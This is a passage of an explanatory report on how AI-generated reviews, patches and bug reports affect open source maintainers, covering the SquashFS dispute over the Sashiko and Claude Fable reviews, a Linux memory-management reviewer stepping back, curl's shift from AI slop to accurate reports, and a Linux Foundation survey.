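Suppose an image states how many entries a table has, and each entry takes up 16 bytes. The kernel multiplies the count by 16 to work out how much memory to reserve. If it stores the result as an unsigned 32-bit number, the largest value it can hold is 4,294,967,295. A count of 268,435,456 gives 4,294,967,296, which is one too many, so the computer drops the part that doesn't fit and leaves zero. With one more entry, the result is 16, and the kernel would reserve 16 bytes for more than 268 million entries and write far past the end of that memory.

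An attacker can put such a count into an image, so a warning about the multiplication is reasonable. The warning is wrong if earlier code has already rejected large counts, but an AI reviewer may not take that into account. Lougher complained that if he used a 32-bit type, the AI would assume the number could take any 32-bit value and would report an overflow. He therefore deliberately chose 16-bit types. A 16-bit count multiplied by 16 is at most 1,048,560, which fits into 32 bits.

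Laight called 16-bit sizes "a recipe for disaster". In C, the language of most of the kernel, the computer widens a 16-bit number to a signed 32-bit one before calculating, then cuts the result back to 16 bits if the code stores it in a 16-bit variable. If the code in the example stored the product in a 16-bit variable, the overflow would occur at a count of 4,096 instead of 268 million. It is also dangerous to copy a 32-bit count from the image into a 16-bit variable without checking it, because 65,537 would become 1.

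Laight also objected to signed types, which allow negative numbers, for values that can't be negative. C makes even unsigned 16-bit numbers signed when it widens them. If two of them are both 50,000, their product is 2.5 billion, which fits in an unsigned 32-bit number but exceeds the signed limit of about 2.1 billion. Laight therefore wanted unsigned 32-bit numbers, the type that had led to the AI's warnings.

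Less than an hour later, Lougher replied that submitting patches to the kernel had become impossible. He said humans complained about the workarounds he needed for the AI, which led to "an endless cycle of changes which get nowhere".

In principle, an explicit check could satisfy both sides. The code could keep the count in an unsigned 32-bit variable and reject the image if the count is above 65,535. That would allow the kind of calculation Laight prefers, and the product still couldn't exceed 1,048,560. The drawback is that the check, unlike the type, isn't part of the number's definition, so anyone who reads only the multiplication has to know that the check exists. Lougher was also adding checks, and Sashiko's contradictions over some of them led to patch 8.

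Testing with a reproducer would be more reliable than arguing about types. Someone can build an image with a count of 268,435,457 and try to use it. If the kernel rejects the image, that warning is wrong, whatever type the variable has. Lougher had run such tests for thirteen patches, but when a review only warns of a possible overflow, the author has to build the image.

### A review by Claude Fable

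Morton, who collects changes for various parts of the kernel besides memory management, has passed SquashFS patches on to Torvalds. Also on 23 November, Morton sent Lougher a second AI review, which he had generated with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. OpenNET's Russian news report *Мэйнтейнер SquashFS оказался на грани ухода из-за AI-рецензирования патчей* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

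The review found a real error in the function that looks up a file by name. With debugging output on, the function could use a null pointer (an address that refers to nothing) and crash the kernel. Few users would have run into this, because debugging output is normally off. Morton wrote a fix himself and described the model's other remarks as mostly optional.

Lougher answered that AI's ability to find fault with everything was wearing him out. He said AI made problems worse because it lacked context, and that its reviews could contradict each other. For instance, Sashiko had called for a check on block sizes, and Claude Fable now flagged that check as a problem. Claude Fable also flagged that his code would reject images with padding between certain tables. Lougher said the format, which he created in 2002, has never allowed such padding.

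He asked Morton to stop handling SquashFS changes. He accused Morton of bullying him for four weeks and said he was close to giving up as maintainer, but would not because that would mean Morton had won. According to OpenNET, the review that set this off contained a correct finding, a fix, and a note that the rest could mostly wait. The request was modest by itself, but he had already revised the patches twice and was dealing with Laight's objections the same day.

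### Why the comments may never run out

An author can get stuck even if each comment is fairly accurate. Suppose an AI reviewer makes at least one unfounded comment on 5% of correct patches and judges each new version afresh. A set of 23 correct patches then gets through without any comment 31% of the time, so an author who has to wait for a clean review needs about three versions on average. If a second AI reviewer with the same error rate must also have no comments, the chance of a clean round falls to 9%, and the average rises to almost eleven versions. With an error rate of 10%, the average is about eleven versions even with one reviewer.

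The real process is somewhat less random, because many comments recur from one version to the next and an author can learn to avoid them. But the calculation also leaves out direct contradictions. If one reviewer demands a check and the other rejects it, more versions can't resolve the conflict, and somebody has to overrule one of them.

Morton's condition in March allowed for this, because an author could refute a comment instead of changing the code. He had also asked Gushchin whether Sashiko could read an author's explanation in the next version and drop the comment. Gushchin's remedy was to write each subsystem's expectations into the model's instructions. For SquashFS, these could state that the format forbids padding between tables, so that Lougher wouldn't have to explain it again. Claude Fable would need the same notes, because Morton ran that review separately.

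### What happened to the patches

On 25 November Lougher posted another version, which he called interim, to find out whether Sashiko's review would still raise problems. He planned to look at the comments from other AI systems after that, although the changes he made in response might trigger more complaints from Sashiko.

OpenNET reports that Morton agreed it was awkward for authors to have to post patches publicly to get Sashiko's review. He had said in March that it would be much better if people could use the service privately, but the obstacles were the high cost to Google and the fear that people would abuse private access. Morton suggested allowing it for developers who already had a certain number of changes in the kernel, but by 30 November nothing had come of the idea. Lougher would presumably have qualified and could have sorted out Sashiko's comments before anyone else saw the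 patches, though this wouldn't have resolved the disagreement with Laight.

Morton added the new version to mm-nonmm-unstable, his branch for changes that don't concern memory management and aren't yet final. From there it entered linux-next for wider testing. Neither step means that Torvalds has accepted the patches. In March Morton had stressed that anything in his unstable branches may still change or be removed.

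### Nobody to block

If the patches are merged, they will protect SquashFS users from faults that an attacker could exploit, some of which exposed files. Lougher, the only maintainer, might not have looked for these faults without the AI reports. But the work took weeks of his time. Part of that time went to changes he made to satisfy a tool, though nobody recorded how many hours. If he had resigned, SquashFS would have lost the person best able to judge future reports.

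Donaldson finds it absurd that "some of the world's most accomplished software developers" have to tell people to investigate a bug before reporting it. In the SquashFS case, one of those developers, Morton, sent the AI review. He had sorted the remarks by importance and supplied a fix, which is close to what Donaldson asks of a good reporter. Blocking careless strangers might have spared Lougher some of the earlier reports, but it would not have stopped anything that Morton and Sashiko sent.

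Stoakes's proposals from March fit this case better. He wanted the maintainers of each part of memory management to decide which of Sashiko's comments mattered, and to consider only the most serious ones, and only if checking them didn't take too long. Under that rule, Lougher could have dismissed the remark about padding with one sentence. But he would have been judging objections to his own patches, with no second SquashFS maintainer to notice if he dismissed a correct one.

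## Memory management: a reviewer steps back from AI-written patches

Stoakes, who had argued with Morton about Sashiko in March, also had to review patches that other people had written with AI. On 10 November 2026 he sent four patches that removed him as a reviewer for several parts of memory management. According to TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*, he said so many AI-generated patch series were arriving that he no longer had the "bandwidth" to review code outside the areas he maintains. He apologised and said he wanted to "make my inbox a little more manageable".

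### The duties he gave up

The file that lists the kernel's maintainers also lists reviewers, who receive patches and comment on them. Anyone who sends a patch is supposed to run a script that reads this file and lists the people to copy. Removing Stoakes's name from the file therefore reduces the email he gets.

According to Goodtech's *Noyau Linux* (2026), the developer stopped reviewing the core memory-management code, the code that frees memory when it runs short, the related code written in Rust, and a section for miscellaneous files. He still maintains other parts of the code.

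Another patch, from August, removes Stoakes as a maintainer of transparent huge pages. The kernel divides memory into small pages, and this feature combines them into much larger ones so that the processor has fewer to track. The patch appears in syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026), the log of an AI model that decides which patches are worth fuzzing. The log doesn't include a reason for the change, so it is weak evidence of the effect of AI. Morton and David Hildenbrand remained maintainers, and Goodtech reports that Stoakes is entrusting the area to Zi Yan, who was already a reviewer there.

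Tom's Hardware quotes Stoakes's estimate that AI slop is now "pretty much half of what I see, if not more". According to Goodtech, he had seen it only occasionally a few months earlier, then weekly, then daily. If the number of worthwhile patches stayed the same, a rise from almost nothing to half would have doubled the total. He gave no count, and because many senders don't admit to using AI, he often has to judge from the patch itself. But Hildenbrand and Mike Rapoport, who also work on memory management, supported him, and several colleagues said the workload was no longer sustainable. Two days earlier, Torvalds had wondered whether the number of AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

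### A shortage of reviewers

AI is not the only cause. Tom's Hardware also mentions a lack of people, and memory management was already short of people before November. In March, in a patch headed *MAINTAINERS*, Stoakes (2026) removed both sub-maintainers of the code that chooses which pages to give up first, "to reflect the reality on the ground". He added reviewers, but Morton was then the only maintainer listed. A month later Morton announced that he would begin to step back. One article wrongly suggested that he had walked out, an account that hliyan called alarmist in *Did the Linux memory management maintainer "just quit"?* But Morton's planned departure means that others will have to take over his work.

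Stoakes also had less time for kernel work. On 9 April he told colleagues that his capacity for work on the official kernel was "dramatically reduced", and in another post that month he wrote that this work was becoming more of a hobby. Between March and July he moved from Oracle to the chip designer Arm. He might therefore have given up some reviewing even without the AI-written patches. Other people offered to help. In July, for example, Lance Yang proposed an additional reviewer for transparent huge pages because of the "ongoing THP review load".

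### Why a poor patch can take more time than a poor report

A bug report is a claim about existing code, and a maintainer with a working reproducer can often check it in minutes. No single test can show that a patch is good, so the reviewer has to understand the existing code, what the patch changes, and how it affects all the other code that relies on the old behaviour.

Suppose a patch frees memory faster by checking whether a page is in use before it takes a lock, rather than after. The patch compiles, passes the tests and makes the kernel faster. But another processor may start using the page between the check and the lock, and then the kernel frees memory that a program is writing to. This might happen once in several million operations. To notice it, a reviewer must work out what else could touch the page at that moment. An author who understands the patch can help, but one who got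 it from a model may not know to consider other uses of the page.

A maintainer who wrongly accepts a patch adds a new bug to the kernel, whereas wrongly dismissing a bug report leaves a bug that was already there.

Reviewing a newcomer's patch usually takes longer than writing the change yourself. Maintainers do it anyway because the newcomer learns from the comments and may one day review other people's patches. That benefit is lost if the author only passes the comments to a model or stops responding. In March, Corbet described a newcomer who had sent many machine-generated patches to fill gaps in the memory-management documentation. Reviewers asked sharp questions and got no answer. Corbet remarked that in the past, someone who had produced so many pages would have cared enough to defend them.

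According to Goodtech, Stoakes said in July that what kills a project is 1,000 sloppy contributions that two or three people have to deal with. If rejecting each one took half an hour, the total would be 500 hours, or about four to six full working weeks per person.

A maintainer can refuse a patch without fully understanding it, because the kernel can usually do without the change. Refusing a report of a possible vulnerability that way is much riskier. A poor patch therefore takes little time if the maintainer can dismiss it at a glance, but much more if they have to justify the refusal in detail. Stoakes, who posts as ljs on a social network for kernel developers, wrote in the spring that the main thing was "to be able to effortlessly dismiss" such submissions.

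Stoakes's estimate of one half concerns patches, so it doesn't measure how many AI-assisted bug reports are false, and his withdrawal doesn't show that false reports drive maintainers away. But bug reports can add to reviewers' work too, because every fix sent with a report is another patch to review. In networking, low-priority, AI-prompted patches already made up a third to a half of the patches one maintainer counted. If Donaldson's proposal leads more people to send fixes with their reports, it will reduce triage work but may increase the reviewing that Stoakes has just cut back.

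### A rework whose author denied using AI

In late spring someone who had never contributed to memory management sent a rework of one of its most complicated parts. Stoakes had been working on the same code, and at first he thought the sender had beaten him to it and made weeks of his work pointless. But he considered the rework unusable and recognised it as the kind of thing a language model would produce.

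The author denied that AI had written the patches and, according to a developer following the exchange, said they used AI only to translate their emails. Stoakes then sent an analysis arguing that the patches were AI slop. Other people defended the author, which Stoakes found exhausting, and some criticised him for being harsh. He spent more hours replying to them, although his complaint was that such patches waste time maintainers don't have.

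He said that other obviously AI-generated patches had been small and reasonable, if unimportant, and that maintainers could accept those. So he objected to the size and quality of this rework as well as to AI. If half of what he sees is slop, the time it takes to review depends heavily on how much of it resembles this rework.

We have mainly Stoakes's side of the story, and he had no proof that a model wrote the code. Much of the argument was about that question, which maintainers didn't need to settle to reject the patches. One developer who replied to him thought the series was probably AI-generated, but that anyone new to a project should start with something small regardless, to earn trust and learn the process. A limit on the size of a first contribution would have let Stoakes decline the rework without accusing anyone. The kernel's security guide already limits newcomers' reports in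 a similar way. A limit on patches would sometimes turn away an expert who is new to the kernel, but they could prove themselves with a smaller patch.

### Whether a language model is just another tool

Stoakes had expected such cases. In January 2026 kernel developers were discussing *Provide guidelines for tool-generated content*, in which Hansen (2026) asked contributors to show their work and make it easy to review, whichever tool they had used. On 8 January Stoakes proposed a stronger text, under which anyone whose tools could generate a whole patch series automatically should expect extra scrutiny, and maintainers would not tolerate slop.

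He argued that language models differ from all earlier tools because people can "end-to-end send patches using this tooling with little to no knowledge". Kernel developers have long used programs that make the same simple change in hundreds of files, but someone has to know what change to ask for. With a language model, a sender can leave the idea, the code, the description and even the replies to the model. The number of patches can therefore grow without any growth in the number of people who know the kernel well enough to review them.

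Torvalds rejected this and called language models "just more tooling". Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*, describes this as his consistent view. Torvalds also thought a rule against slop would be useless because the people who send slop would ignore the rule. A commenter in the forum thread *Torvalds doesn’t want AI-generated submissions to the Linux kernel because* repeats his reasoning that these people "aren't going to document their patches as such".

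In the spring, developers dealt with a contributor whom Stoakes believed to be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. The account had sent more than 370 emails, over half of them within a week or two. According to Corbet, the contributor had earlier wanted to maintain a directory of shared kernel code, then moved on to memory management. The person behind the account said that only some of the work was AI-generated, but Stoakes didn't believe this. About 40 of the account's changes were already in the kernel, and one developer asked whether to undo them all, because nobody could trust the sender's assurance that they had the right to submit the code. Stoakes was open to that but described the accepted changes as trivial. Maintainers had refused the only substantial series of changes.

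This supports Stoakes's claim that something has changed, since few people could send that much kernel code by hand in so short a time. It also supports Torvalds's point about rules, because a dishonest sender can deny using AI. The two disagree mainly about what a rule is for. Torvalds judged it by whether it would stop the senders, while Stoakes wanted a rule that maintainers could cite when they refused a patch. The May argument suggests that such a rule would have some value, because Stoakes spent much of his time on people who thought he was being unfair.

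Like Donaldson, Stoakes also wanted a better way to exclude people who abuse the process. He suggested a bot that would detect AI-written messages and reject them. Alternatively, when a patch was openly AI-assisted, the bot could ask the sender to explain it and check whether AI had written the explanation too. He had found a language model good at recognising AI-written text. But he warned that developers could become paranoid, and said they should set a high bar before accusing anyone.

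### Disclosure and human responsibility

The kernel's policy on AI-assisted patches came out of a meeting of leading maintainers in late 2025. Levin wrote down what they had agreed, in a form that AI coding assistants could read as well. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the rules came out with Linux 7.0 and gives the three points of agreement:

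- a human is accountable for every patch
- purely machine-generated submissions are unwelcome
- contributors disclose their use of AI tools

Levin had promised to document the consensus but not to enforce it. Accountability is the easiest of the three to apply, because a maintainer can ask the sender to explain the code and refuse the patch if they can't. The other two depend on knowing how the sender made the patch.

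In July, developers argued about the tag that disclosed AI use. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, shortened it to leave out the model's name, because he considered naming the model free advertising. Hildenbrand still found the tag of little use, because it didn't show what the AI had done and a patch without it might still have involved AI. Stoakes replied that it at least let him start a conversation with people who admitted using AI and point the others to the rules. Kroah-Hartman wanted to keep it and said that if people lied, "that's on them". Another developer noted that nobody could enforce it, and that someone had probably lied in this way in memory management. Two maintainers said they used information about AI use to decide how to review a patch, and one also used it to set the patch's priority, but neither needed it in a tag.

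By October developers had agreed to drop the required tag and ask for the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that if serious defects turn up later, nobody will easily know whether AI-generated code caused them. The letter stays in the mailing list's archive, so people should still be able to find out with more searching, if the author was honest. The cover letter is arguably better for reviewers, since it has room to explain what the model did.

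Stoakes does not want to keep AI out of the kernel. In a post from the spring, he wrote that it could be "a huge force multiplier" if an experienced human checks the results, people accept the tool's limits and everyone is honest. He thinks it is useful for automated review and for finding and analysing bugs, but sees little value in having it write patches, because the code is "never that great".

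Torvalds now also uses AI to help write patches. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* reports a 23-fold speed-up in a synthetic test. According to an LWN passage that LPAR quotes, he ends each session by spending a couple of hours on clean-up, when the model checks, for example, that the code matches the comments. This meets Stoakes's condition that an expert be involved. A newcomer could do the same clean-up, but would be less able to tell whether the code and the comments were both wrong.

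## curl: from invented vulnerabilities to accurate reports in bulk

Unlike the kernel's security team, Stenberg has published for years how many reports curl receives and how many are accurate, so curl's figures show more clearly how AI-assisted reports have changed.

curl consists of a command-line program and a library, libcurl, which other programs use to transfer data. Stenberg estimates that it has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, printers and much else. As of October 2026, six people assess all the security reports, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl 8.23.0*.

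### Paying for vulnerabilities

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting vulnerabilities. It received the reports through HackerOne, a website that runs such programmes. By late 2024, according to Stenberg, a low-severity vulnerability earned roughly $500 and a high-severity one almost $5,000.

The programme attracted bad reports long before people could use chatbots to write them. In the first year, only six of the 112 reports (about 5%) described real vulnerabilities. Some people complained that anyone could edit the project's wiki, although wikis are meant to allow this. But maintainers could dismiss most of the bad reports within minutes, and the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities rose to about 18% over the next four and a half years.

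In late 2024 Stenberg was more worried about wrong reports that were long and well written. He wrote that "the better crap we get, the worse the problem gets", because such reports took much longer to disprove.

### An attack on a feature that HTTP/3 doesn't have

On 14 July 2025, in *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg listed 21 reports that he considered AI slop, including one titled "HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit".

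HTTP is the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. Its second and third versions can run several transfers, called streams, over one connection. In HTTP/2, a program could declare that stream A depends on stream B. If it also declared that B depends on A, badly written code at the other end might loop forever. The idea behind the report is therefore sound, but the designers of HTTP/3 left out stream dependencies, so this loop can't occur there.

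Someone who knows both protocols well could be suspicious from the title alone. Anyone else on the team would have to look for the code the report describes, fail to find it, and check that they hadn't looked in the wrong place.

Two other titles on the list concern strcpy, a standard function that copies text without checking whether it fits into the space reserved for it. A call to strcpy is safe if earlier code has checked the length, so a call alone doesn't prove that there is a vulnerability. In his talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg mentions such false alarms, along with reports about functions that don't exist.

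### The end of the rewards

The share of real vulnerabilities fell to about 5% again in 2025. curl's policy of banning anyone who submitted AI slop and ridiculing them in public did not stop the reports.

The rewards made guessing worthwhile, since even a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500 is worth $5 on average for thirty seconds' work. A fee for each report would have made guessing unprofitable, and people kept suggesting one to Stenberg. He decided against it because handling international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings.

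The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports on 31 January 2026. By then it had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities through its bounty programme and paid out over $100,000. Ending the payments risked driving away the few skilled people who had found most of the real bugs. Five people had earned 44 of the first 69 rewards.

Real reports kept coming without the money. In November Stenberg wrote that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026, almost as many as in the nearly seven years when it paid rewards. Some of the 81 came from scans by AI companies rather than from unpaid volunteers.

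### More reports, and better ones

In *High-Quality Chaos*, a post of 22 April 2026, Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them were real vulnerabilities. Almost every report now involved AI to some degree.

The table converts the figures he has given at various times into monthly rates. The December row covers only three weeks, which may have been unusually busy.

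| Period | Reports a month | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to April 2020 | about 9 | 5% | yes |
| April 2020 to late 2024 | about 7 | 18% | yes |
| First half of 2025 | about 9 | 5% | yes |
| Three weeks in December 2025 | about 39 | 7% (2 of 27) | yes |
| February 2026 | 8 | 1 of 8 | no |
| April 2026 | about 36 | 15–16% | no |

The December figures come from Stenberg's weekly emails to subscribers. He counted six reports in the 13 December email, twelve in the next one and nine in the one after Christmas, which also mentions a report of 736 lines. The April rate comes from his 18 April email, where he gave an average of one report every 20 hours. The flow is uneven, and a few days later he wrote that several days had passed without a report.

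In May Stenberg wrote that curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his working days on them. For each one he had to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, find out when the bug had entered the code, and write a public description. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

On 22 October, in "ignore the slop", Stenberg wrote that slop had been practically gone since spring. curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all made with some help from AI, and they were typically accurate. He complained that the reports run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive, and that the models, like human reporters, are bad at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability. But many reports now come with a good reproducer, which used to be difficult for reporters to produce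 and now takes "a prompt or two".

Reports can be "typically accurate" without most of them being useful. When curl assessed the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanning service, Stenberg said, for comparison, that about 43% of the ordinary reports earlier in 2026 had described bugs that were not vulnerabilities. Another 15% or so had described vulnerabilities, so about 58% identified a real problem, compared with 35% over the first five and a half years of the bounty. The remaining 42% described neither. At April's rate, that is about 15 reports a month, more than curl received in total in a typical month of early 2025.

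Many of these 15 are probably not slop in Stenberg's sense. Some are duplicates, which he says are now very detailed. Others correctly describe something curl's documentation already warns about. For example, people regularly report "zip bombs", tiny files that become enormous when curl decompresses them. In his email of 13 March, Stenberg said curl would start applying its file size limit to the expanded data as well, which he hoped would end those reports.

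### What improved the reports

Three explanations are possible. The models may have got better, the people who only wanted money may have left, or different people may be sending the reports.

The end of the rewards can't explain why curl receives so many more real vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2025, it received roughly one every two months through the programme. At a rate of 15% to 16%, the 36 reports in April 2026 would include five or six. Cancelling a reward may discourage people from sending bad reports, but it doesn't help anyone find ten times as many real bugs. Removing the fifth of reports that were obvious slop would also have raised the share of real vulnerabilities in 2025 only from 5% to about 6%. So most of the improvement must come from better models or from more people who use them well.

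The reason the slop disappeared is less clear. When curl stopped paying, it also moved its reports from HackerOne to the code-sharing site GitHub. By 12 February fewer reports were arriving, though some were already slop. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg wondered whether the senders just hadn't found the new address yet. He moved back to HackerOne at the end of the month because GitHub lacked features the team needed. Although curl still offered no money, new reports arrived immediately, as though people had been waiting for HackerOne to reopen. The move to GitHub therefore probably accounts for a good part of February's drop in volume. Two weeks after the return to HackerOne, Stenberg said only that slop "may" have become rarer and that no reporter had asked about a reward.

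Figures from other projects also suggest that money was only part of the cause. HackerOne compared curl with other open source projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. In 2025 the number of reports to those projects stayed level or fell slightly, while the number to curl rose sharply. Stenberg still suspected that money was a big part of the cause, but he couldn't explain why curl had attracted so much more abuse than the others.

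The kernel developers saw the same improvement within weeks of curl, although they had not just cancelled a bounty. In The Register's *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore* (2026), published around 1 April, Kroah-Hartman said that "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". According to The Register, he didn't know whether the tools had improved or more people had begun to look. Because the timing was so close, the improvements at the two projects probably have a common cause other than the end of curl's bounty.

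The remaining explanations are that the models improved or that different people are sending the reports, and curl's figures can't distinguish between the two. Most reporters have never written to the project before, many use pseudonyms, and they rarely say which model they used. Someone who sent slop in December could have sent an accurate report in April with a newer model, and Stenberg would have no way of knowing.

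Good AI-assisted reports existed before the change. In mid-December, while curl was still paying, all three vulnerabilities waiting for publication had been found with AI tools, although two of that week's six reports were slop. Skilled users were already getting good results when others were not. The easier reproducers suggest that newer models closed some of this gap, because a model that builds and runs a test can discard many mistakes before anyone sends a report.

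curl could measure how rewards affect the volume of slop by offering them again for a few months, but it has no plans to. Under its current disclosure policy, the project never pays for vulnerabilities.

### Whether curl could ignore the reports

Stenberg wrote "ignore the slop" in reply to people who object to AI on ethical grounds and tell him not to let large AI companies control the project. They use "slop" for anything made with AI, including accurate reports.

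His main answer is that a vulnerability endangers users no matter how it was found. Leaving it in the code because a model found it would betray them. Open source software normally comes without a guarantee, so no law obliges curl to fix anything, but the project would lose its reputation for quality if it didn't. Some of its developers, including Stenberg, also sell support and owe their customers secure releases.

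In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a vulnerability that curl could have missed. Tong had used the company's scanner to find a use-after-free, a bug in which a program uses memory it has already given back. If someone uploaded data to a malicious server over HTTP/2, the server could break off the transfer at a certain moment, fill the memory with its own data and run code on the user's machine. Stenberg considered a successful attack unlikely, since the upload had to be about the right size and the attacker had to know how the program arranged its memory. A crash was more likely. Even so, it was one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time, and only the third since 2021 that the project rated as high severity. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

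Yet curl ignored security reports for the month of July 2026, closing its HackerOne form and disregarding emails about vulnerabilities. Stenberg called the break the "summer of bliss" and described it as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Within days the maintainers felt relieved, and they went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. The organisation that oversees curl's CVEs had warned him that its rules require an answer about some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours, but no such case came up. In August he didn't know whether attackers had taken advantage of the break, but said it would surprise him if they had.

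The pause contradicts his argument less than it may seem to, because reports were delayed by at most a month and paying customers still received help. But it shows that a serious project can put its developers' well-being ahead of a quick response, at some risk to users. Stenberg had hoped to get more money for developers in the spring, and the pause gave companies that rely on curl a reason to buy support, but none did. He concludes that they weren't worried, though many may not have known about the pause.

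### What stricter rules would save

Donaldson would accept the September report because Tong sent a complete setup for reproducing the bug. Donaldson and Stenberg want much the same from a reporter. Stenberg advises reporters to include a reproducer, a patch and the affected versions, to stay available for questions, and to begin with a short paragraph written by a human. He says someone who can't write that paragraph doesn't understand the bug well enough to report it.

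Donaldson and Stenberg disagree about how common worthless reports still are. Donaldson, writing almost six weeks after "ignore the slop", still treats them as a common nuisance. Stenberg says curl doesn't have this problem, though many people still believe it does. Donaldson gives no count, but he worries mainly about small hobby projects. curl is famous, has published its requirements and has a team to enforce them, so its experience may not apply to an image viewer with one developer.

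They also differ on whether being stricter would reduce the work. At two hours per report, the figure Donaldson uses, April's 36 reports would take 72 hours. A rule that removed all 15 reports that described no real problem would save 30 hours and leave 42. At the same rate, the nine reports a month of early 2025, including the slop, would have taken 18 hours. So even a perfect filter would leave curl with more than twice as much work as it had in early 2025.

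A real filter would save less time, because a zip bomb, like any other documented behaviour, is easy to reproduce. In May, curl received a scan by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were documented behaviour and one was an ordinary bug. A reporter could have sent a working demonstration of each of the three and still been wrong to call it a vulnerability.

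Blocking people who keep sending bad reports would help even less, because most reporters are new.

### Minor vulnerabilities in the open

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub. HackerOne is now only for vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and for reporters who aren't sure of the severity. According to Stenberg, the team can quickly tell that more than 90% of reports are below high severity. If someone sends one of these to HackerOne, the team closes it, publishes it and asks them to resubmit it on GitHub.

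A maintainer marks each new public report for assessment, and anyone may comment on whether it is a vulnerability and how serious it is. The team then labels the report as low, medium or no vulnerability. The team merges the fix as soon as the fix works, but doesn't send the details to the CVE database until the next release, which may be several weeks later.

Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share it. Whenever curl announces fixes, many researchers give them to their models and look for similar mistakes nearby. If they can see a fix earlier, they may find those mistakes before the release instead of after it.

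The drawback is that attackers can read the reports too, which gives them a little longer to exploit the vulnerabilities before users can update. Stenberg calls this unfortunate but sees no way to avoid it. He thinks reporters are unlikely to publish a serious vulnerability by mistaking it for a minor one, because they hardly ever understate what they have found. curl's rule for public handling depends on severity, which the team can assess for itself, whereas the kernel's depends on whether AI found the bug, which only the reporter knows.

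curl also considered dismissing all vulnerabilities of low severity, which would have saved far more time. But a reporter who doesn't get a CVE from curl can appeal, and if the bug is a real vulnerability, somebody else will assign one. An appeal takes time even when curl wins. In February, a reporter disputed the project's decision about a bug that affected only web addresses beginning with a dot, which the internet's normal address system doesn't allow. MITRE, the organisation that handles such disputes, asked curl for its reasons three times. It agreed with curl on 24 June, more than six months after the team had fixed the bug.

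Models produce many reports of this kind because they try combinations of settings that no real program is likely to use. In September, libcurl had 312 options for a transfer, which make over 48,000 possible pairs and about five million sets of three, too many for the documentation to cover. When a strange combination does something unexpected, the model and its user tend to report it as a vulnerability. Stenberg now intends to reject more of these reports on the grounds that the behavior harms nobody. If he does, a fall in the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities would no longer show that the reports were getting worse.

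## What other open source projects report and which rules they set

Linux and curl run on billions of devices, so their developers' experience may not be typical. The evidence on other projects consists of one recent survey, a few studies of the code-sharing site GitHub, and scattered remarks by maintainers. Most of it is about pull requests rather than bug reports. A pull request is a proposed code change, GitHub's equivalent of a patch emailed to a kernel mailing list.

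### A quarter of incoming code changes

On 20 October 2026 the Linux Foundation published *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, a survey of 234 open source contributors and maintainers. The survey, sponsored by the software company Red Hat, reports that one in four incoming pull requests is low-quality "AI slop". The foundation's press release, *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, puts the share at 31% for projects with more than 50 contributors.

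The figure depends on what the respondents counted as slop. Carter, the foundation's head of research, writes in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* of "low-quality, AI-generated submissions", which excludes good patches written with AI. But Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes the same figure as covering changes that are "low quality or AI-generated", which would also include good AI-assisted work and bad human work. If some respondents read the question that way, the real share of slop is lower than reported.

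The 25% comes from the estimates of 111 respondents rather than a count of pull requests, as Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report*. If the foundation averaged their answers, a project with five pull requests a month counted as much as one with five hundred. Large projects usually receive far more pull requests, so the share among all pull requests would then be closer to 31%.

The foundation recruited survey respondents through its newsletters and social media and those of partners such as Red Hat. The Linux Foundation offered respondents a discount on its training courses. People who maintain a small program alone and have no contact with the foundation were unlikely to hear of the survey.

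Among maintainers of large projects, 69% reported more contributions since generative AI arrived, compared with 59% of all maintainers, and 64% said that AI-assisted contributions had made reviews longer. Their most common concern was burnout, at 63%, followed by the quality of contributions, at 60%. That gap represents at most about seven of the 234 respondents, so a few different answers could have reversed the order. Maintainers of smaller projects still worry most about quality.

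Six in ten contributors said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. This is consistent with what the maintainers report, because people who read the foundation's newsletters are probably not the ones who send slop.

Of the 119 respondents who answered a question about rules, 35% said their project has a formal policy permitting AI and 10% said it bans AI contributions. Another 23% plan to write a policy, and 32% have none and don't intend to. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) looked for such policies in 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found them in 118, or 12%, far below the survey's 45%. Some projects may have added rules since the paper came out in May, and a survey about AI tends to attract people whose projects have already discussed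 it. Among projects with a policy, the share that opposes AI is similar in both sources. About 22% ban it in the survey, and 22% discourage or ban it in Hora and Robbes's sample.

### Scarcer figures on bug reports

Evidence on how many bug reports are false comes from Liu and colleagues' study of public bug reports and a few statements from individual projects. None of the percentages above measures this.

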